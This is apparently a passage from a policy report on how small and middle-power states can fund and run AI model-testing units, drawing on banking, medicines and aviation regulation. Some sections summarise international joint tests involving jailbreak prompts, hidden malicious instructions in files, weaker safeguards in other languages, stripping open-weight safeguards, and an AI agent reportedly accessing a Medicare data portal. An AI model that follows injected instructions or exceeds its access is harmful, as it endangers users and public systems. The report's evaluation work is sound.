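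Several findings suggest that federal examiners were not too harsh. The gap between federal and state scores was wider in states where more banks failed and where banks had repaid less of their 2008 bailout money. Banks with much worse federal than state scores were also more likely to become "problem banks" later. This last finding is weaker evidence, because a problem bank is one that examiners have scored 4 or 5, so tough examiners could produce both the worse federal scores and the later problem status. The published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* concludes only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

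Of the causes studied, concern for the local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and federal examiners grew by about half. Closing a bank reduces local jobs and lending, so state examiners were most lenient when the economy was weak, which is also when banks were most likely to need firm treatment. Skill mattered too, as the gap was smaller in states that spent more of their budget on training or had more experienced examiners.

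Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that the revolving door made state examiners lenient. States where more examiners went on to jobs in finance were stricter, perhaps because their examiners were better and so more employable. Three of the four researchers also wrote the study of bank regulators' careers, which had similar findings. Both studies use statewide figures, which can hide favours to one particular future employer.

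Pooling supervision with a lenient partner can also make it less strict. After a rotation scheme cut federal examiners' participation from every year to every other examination, scores at the banks involved improved relative to similar banks outside the scheme, while their capital fell slightly. The study's recommendation for Europe was "tripwires" that would let a distant supervisor step in, especially in hard times and at large banks. The ECB has the legal authority to do this, but if national supervisors supply three-quarters of a team, people with local loyalties may decide what the team's coordinator hears.

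### What made borrowed expertise credible

No experiment has tested which features of these arrangements matter most, so the case for them comes from comparing how the institutions work. In medicines regulation, the most useful feature is access to the full foreign report. With only the approval, Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) would know that another agency was satisfied, but not why. That agency might have accepted a small trial because its patients had no other treatment, a reason that would not apply in a country with a good alternative. HSA does not depend on the foreign agency's goodwill to see the report, because the company must supply it to use the quick route.

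A regulator also needs enough skilled staff to challenge what it reads. The Access agencies scheduled 40 days to check one another's work. The ECB had the information and the authority, but some teams had about two ECB staff to question a much larger national contingent. FANR could use the South Korean review sensibly because it had hired people who had done such reviews.

HSA, Swissmedic and FANR also have the legal power to keep a product or reactor out of use until the applicant answers their questions. Most AI institutes lack this power. Without it, a regulator could find a mistake in a foreign report and have no way to make the company correct it.

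### When the foreign agency weakens

Aviation offers a warning about relying on another country's regulator. For decades, regulators around the world largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of Boeing aircraft, but the agency had delegated much of the checking of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two crashes of the aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China and the European Union grounded it before the American regulator did. The European agency also made its own assessment before letting the aircraft return in January 2021, which it could do only because it still had engineers with the necessary expertise.

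Drug regulators face the same risk. The FDA is one of Singapore's reference agencies, and its 2025 job cuts could prompt experienced reviewers to leave, even though the cuts spared their posts. A foreign government would see the effect only later, in slower or less detailed reports, and one that no longer read them closely might miss it.

Asking for two approvals helps if the two agencies make different mistakes. If each would miss a serious fault one time in 20 and their errors are independent, both will miss it one time in 400, but the chance stays close to one in 20 if the second agency has largely accepted the first one's analysis. Four of Singapore's six reference agencies are also its partners in the Access Consortium, so approvals from Australia and Canada might rest on a single review of the clinical trials. HSA requires a complete independent assessment, which would probably exclude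 such a pair, but its staff would have to check how each agency reached its decision.

The safest protection for a small country is to keep doing some assessments itself. This costs more than accepting every foreign decision, and it can look wasteful while the foreign agencies are performing well. Singapore's own assessments of vaccines and antibiotics meet a local medical need and give its reviewers regular practice at judging drugs without a foreign report.

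## What a small or middle-power state can build to test frontier models

Several small states and middle powers already have an AI institute. Most are much smaller than AISI, and none can keep a model off the national market the way Singapore's drug regulator can block a medicine. Their staff can test models that are already public, but they need a lab's consent to see an unreleased one.

### Institutes in seven countries

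Australia's AI safety institute is a branch of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of internal papers disclosed by the department, gives its funding as A$29.8 million over four years and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The institute has no statutory powers, and only one of its four teams tests models. The others track new risks, advise regulators and handle requests from the rest of government. If the teams shared the money equally, the testing team would have less than A$2 million a year.

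Australian ministers announced the institute in November 2025 and planned for it to start testing frontier models by the end of April 2026. The Attorney-General's Department has since confirmed that testing has begun. The institute's head, Kate Conroy, came from the air force, where she led work on AI.

Canada's institute has C$50 million over five years and AISI has about A$120 million a year, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. On average, Australia spends one-sixteenth as much as AISI.

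| Country | Where the institute sits | Some of its work on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A branch of the industry department | Cyber tests of AI agents; a study of risks when several agents interact |
| Canada | The industry department, with research through outside bodies | Tests in Farsi; a paper on what evaluators should publish |
| France | A partnership of existing agencies, coordinated from the prime minister's office | A new way to instruct models that grade tests; a paper on testing with few resources |
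| India | A network of universities and research bodies under the government's IndiaAI Mission | Research projects at member institutions |
| Japan | The state's Information-technology Promotion Agency | Tests in Japanese |
| Singapore | A research centre at Nanyang Technological University | Leadership of two international tests |
| South Korea | A state-funded electronics research institute | Tests of how a model's size affects its safety |

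Staff numbers are hard to compare because the French and Indian institutes rely on people employed by other bodies. The South Korean institute planned for about 30 staff when it opened in November 2024.

South Korea has gone furthest in giving its government legal powers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, places safety duties on developers of the largest models and requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative. But the science ministry, not the institute, enforces the Act, and the maximum fine when it took effect was 30 million won, or about $20,000.

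### The international network

Nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. All the countries in the table except India belong to it, along with Kenya, the UK and the US. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*, 2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a return to long-term priorities and announced that Britain would coordinate the network. The narrower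 purpose may help hold the network together, since governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to measure a model. Members still have their own interests, though, and NIST (2026) said that the American centre would use the network's discussions to advocate for US interests.

At their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network's members completed their first guide to good practice, mainly for private evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They plan further guidance on testing agents. Members gain methods and partners, but no right to see a lab's unreleased models.

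### How far testers in different countries agree

In the network's first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores they recorded on school mathematics and on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

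| Institute | School mathematics | Reading test |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (first result 89.9%) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one. The three teams shared their code and records, and found that they had used different limits on answer length and different methods of extracting the final answer. After they fixed these differences, the scores nearly matched.

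The gap in the reading scores had a different cause. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving their prompts, while the other two teams had used simple ones. No team had made a mistake, but if a score of 80 had marked a dangerous ability, only one of the three institutes would have reported it. A small institute therefore can't easily use a score from abroad without the prompts and code that produced it.

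The second exercise covered ten languages and two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, including requests for help with crimes and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful answer.

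The third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, and nine members divided the work (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Singapore led and ran the tests for fraud and leaks of private information, while members with native speakers translated the tasks and judged the results. Britain led the work on hacking. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran those tests, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse them.

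The researchers also had two other models grade the agents' behaviour on fraud and leaks. These models disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the model and the language. The models were usually more lenient, and disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Human graders sometimes disagreed with one another, for example over whether sending someone's personal data to a doctor was harmful.

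Faulty tests were another source of error. In the hacking exercise, 13% to 40% of the failed attempts on one set of tasks, depending on the model, showed signs of a fault in the test environment. One task gave the agent the wrong name for a file, and four of the ten attempts at it failed for that reason. Testers who looked only at the scores would have underestimated the models.

The samples were also small, with 156 fraud and leak tasks per model in each language. At a pass rate near 50%, chance could produce a gap of about 11 points between two independent runs of that size. One model passed 57.1% of the English tasks and 47.4% of the Farsi ones, a gap of 9.7 points. Seah and colleagues were therefore right to put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact scores.

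### Why testing is harder for these states

A lab gains less from testing by a small country than from testing by AISI, whose staff have found flaws worth fixing. Each extra team also takes up the lab's engineers' time and adds to the risk of a leak. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get days with a model when they need weeks. Testers from a smaller country may therefore get no time with it before release. Australia has signed memorandums of understanding with frontier labs, according to its AI Safety Institute, but such agreements usually let the lab decide what to share.

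Specialists are scarce everywhere, and a small country may have only a handful who have tested a frontier model. Australia supplemented its own staff for the joint tests with researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Emigration makes the shortage worse. A tester in a country without a frontier lab usually has to leave to join one, and the country loses the skill altogether, whereas a tester at Britain's AISI can join a lab in London and still advise the government or return to it.

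Foreign institutes also have little reason to test a small country's languages or public systems. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that Australia proposed the regulator after an AI agent accessed a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. AISI would have had no reason to examine that portal.

### What a state can do without a lab's permission

The costs below assume that a state pays its testers about what AISI does. An experienced tester on a £110,000 salary would then cost around £170,000 a year, including employer taxes, pension, office space and security.

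Specialising in a language is the cheapest way to add something other countries lack. The third joint test required translating 156 tasks and 132 software tools into each language. Suppose each item takes an hour to translate and half an hour for someone else to check. If two agents then attempt every task, and two people each spend half an hour reviewing the record of each attempt, the whole job takes about 20 weeks of one person's time, or less than £80,000.

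Canada's work on Farsi shows why a native speaker is worth having. When a task looked harmless but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agents scored as safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers read the records and concluded that the agents were worse at carrying out Farsi instructions, not more cautious, which the scores alone would not have shown. They expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

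A state can also specialise in one risk, such as fraud against its own payment system. This costs more because its staff must write and update the tests themselves, but Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks to the joint exercise without a large institute. But a country that specialises learns nothing about other risks unless another institute shares its findings.

Testers can download open-weight models, remove their safeguards and train them further, which labs seldom allow outsiders to do with their best closed models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were roughly as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Renting 16 chips at £2 an hour each to run such models all year would cost about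 £280,000.

These tests come too late to stop a release, but the models are dangerous in themselves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no lab can enforce a safeguard on a model once people have downloaded it. A government that knows what these models can do could warn its hospitals and banks. It would also know roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier, at least in hacking.

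Relying on AISI's results would require perhaps two people able to read them critically, at about £340,000 a year. But a published summary rarely includes all the reasoning they would need to rely on the results safely, and they could not repeat some of the tests. Zero Energy, for example, used versions of OpenAI's models that are not publicly available. Relying on the American centre is harder still, since it has stopped publishing.

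### Options that depend on other people

Small states could pool their testers. If five countries each supplied four people, the team of 20 could cover several kinds of risk, and a lab would have to negotiate access once instead of five times. The joint tests show that institutes can divide up work on public models, but they provide no evidence about unreleased models, where a lab might worry about how five governments would handle its secrets. Members should commit named people for a fixed period, to avoid the staff shortfalls that the European Central Bank had when it relied on national supervisors.

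A government can gain testing expertise without a long recruitment campaign by hiring private evaluators. Scale AI, which trains and tests models for other companies, announced an agreement with the American institute in 2025 and said it hoped to offer similar programmes to the network's other members. A few months later Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company. A government that had hired Scale would have had to find another evaluator or accept a conflict of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. A government could write both conditions into its contract with an evaluator, along with the right to end the contract if the evaluator's ownership changes.

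Singapore is trying to build up this market. Its government set up a pilot that pairs private testing firms with companies deploying AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. The pilot focuses more on finished products than on frontier models, but it could give local testers experience they would otherwise have to go abroad for.

A state can also make testing a condition of its own purchases, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends, especially in health and defence. This can secure documents and tests of the version the government is buying, but probably not a say over the release. Suppose the contract earns a lab £5 million a year in profit, and hosting testers costs the lab £100,000 in engineers' time. The lab has good reason to agree. But if the government wants the lab to delay a worldwide release by a week, and the new model brings in £40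 million a week, the lab will give up the contract. No institute has yet published results obtained this way, so the case for this option is still theoretical.

Requiring tests before a model enters the market carries a greater risk, because a lab could leave a small country out of its launch. A market as large as the EU can be too valuable for a lab to skip. Some countries can bargain with other things, such as energy and land for data centres. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports that Australia's cyber chief has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to train frontier models in Australia. Training there would bring part of a lab's work within reach of Australian law, but it would also give the government a reason to keep the lab happy.

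Recruiting citizens back from the labs brings in the skills that are hardest to teach. Anthropic's pay range in London starts at £260,000, and matching that would cost about £195,000 a year more than employing an experienced tester at £110,000. Some people would accept less to go home. A government could also start by hiring experienced foreigners, as the UAE did for its nuclear regulator. Returning staff may own shares in a lab and have friends there, and a small unit has few other people who could take over their work on that lab's models.

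### A unit of 20 people

A unit of 20 could have a director on £130,000, three senior testers on £145,000 each (AISI's top salary for technical staff), seven experienced testers on £110,000, four junior testers on £70,000, two security and computing staff on £70,000, and three legal and administrative staff on £55,000. Salaries would total £1.92 million. The table adds employer taxes and pensions at 30% of pay, overheads of £25,000 a person, and budgets for computing and outside specialists. It also shows what units of eight and 50 could do. The unit of eight has five testers, one of them senior, and the unit of 50 has 38, eight of them senior.

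| | 8 people | 20 people | 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | £0.80m | £1.92m | £4.79m |
| Employer taxes and pensions | £0.24m | £0.58m | £1.44m |
| Overheads | £0.20m | £0.50m | £1.25m |
| Rented chips for open-weight models | £0.14m | £0.28m | £1.12m |
| Fees for using closed models | £0.15m | £0.50m | £2.00m |
| Outside specialists | £0.15m | £0.50m | £1.50m |
| **Total a year** | **£1.68m** | **£4.28m** | **£12.10m** |
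| Full studies of one risk in one model | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Quick checks of a new model | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Joint exercises with other institutes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Repeats of another institute's result | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The lower half of the table assumes that each tester works 44 weeks a year and spends a third of that time maintaining tests and equipment. That leaves the 14 testers in the middle unit about 410 person-weeks a year for everything else. A full study takes 30 person-weeks (five people for six weeks), a quick check four, a joint exercise 40 and a repeat 20. The programme in the table uses 340 of the 410 person-weeks and leaves the rest for advising ministers and covering vacancies.

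The £500,000 in fees would pay for a reasonable number of long tests, about 4,000 or 1,600 Zero Energy runs at the typical cost of $168 or $429, depending on the model. A state might save money by limiting repeat runs and the amount of text an agent can process. In the third joint exercise, running each hacking task ten times gave hardly more certainty than five, and doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. But those agents were fairly weak, and AISI has found that higher limits change the measured ability of some models. Seah and colleagues advise trying different settings on a few tasks before each full test.

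Pay is the least certain part of the estimate. If the state had to pay its ten most experienced testers £260,000 each, the total would rise from £4.28 million to about £6.1 million. Australia's institute receives an average of about £3.7 million a year, which would pay for most of the 20-person unit if the institute did nothing else. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Chaney, 2026) proposes A$100 million a year, which would pay for four 50-person units.

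A unit of 20 would depend on others to learn what unreleased models can do, unless a lab gave it access. It would probably also have to leave tests that require secret knowledge of weapons to states with large weapons laboratories. A project like Zero Energy, which took AISI five months, would take up much of the unit's year. A unit of 50 could build one such test of its own while a second team worked on chemistry or biology. A unit of eight could do little more than check other institutes' work, test models in its country's language and try out new models quickly. That may still be worth £1.68 million to a government that would otherwise have nobody to ask whether a foreign report was sound.

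According to UK AISI's summary, France's institute advises units this small to first work out which decision a test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests and go deeper only if those find something. For example, a health ministry choosing between two models for hospital use needs a comparison in the local language more than another estimate of how well each can hack.

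### Signs that a small unit is credible

Outsiders can't watch the tests, so their most direct check is whether the unit can reproduce another institute's result. Its staff should choose a published result, write down their method, and run the test before they see the other team's code. They should then publish their first score along with any correction. Singapore did this when it published both 89.9% and 96.2%, which is better evidence of its honesty than the corrected score alone would be. To tell a real gap of five points from chance, each team would need about 770 tasks, five times as many as the joint exercise had in each language. Even a perfect match on an older model would not show that the unit could bring out the abilities of a new one.

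Publishing findings that someone powerful dislikes is evidence of independence that is harder to fake. The joint exercises do not yet provide this evidence, because the institutes did not disclose in their reports which model did worse. Anonymity was reasonable for a study of methods, and it may have helped the institutes to agree. But one of the models in the second exercise came from the French company Mistral, and France was among the testers, so a French finding that named Mistral's model as the weaker one would be strong evidence of independence. A small unit could commit to publishing every result within, say, 60 days, leaving out only details that would help someone do harm, so that readers could notice when a report was missing.

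The unit should also publish its staff's interests. In Australia, the ordinary public service rules on conflicts of interest apply to the institute's employees, but outsiders cannot tell from those rules who has worked for which lab. A unit of 20 could list senior staff by name, with their past employers and shareholdings, and give totals for junior staff. For each lab, it could also report how many of the people who tested the lab's models had once worked there.

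Finally, the unit has to keep working when experienced people leave. If testers left as fast as the recent recruits in Lucca and colleagues' study of bank regulators, about 14% a year, a unit with 14 testers would lose two in an ordinary year. If both were senior, one senior tester would remain. The unit with five testers starts with only one senior tester.

A director can test how well the unit would work without its senior testers before any of them resign. Two of them could stand aside while their colleagues repeat an old evaluation from the written instructions. If the new score is close to the old one, the knowledge is in the unit's records and its other staff. If it is much lower, the unit can learn what is missing while the two testers are still there to explain it.
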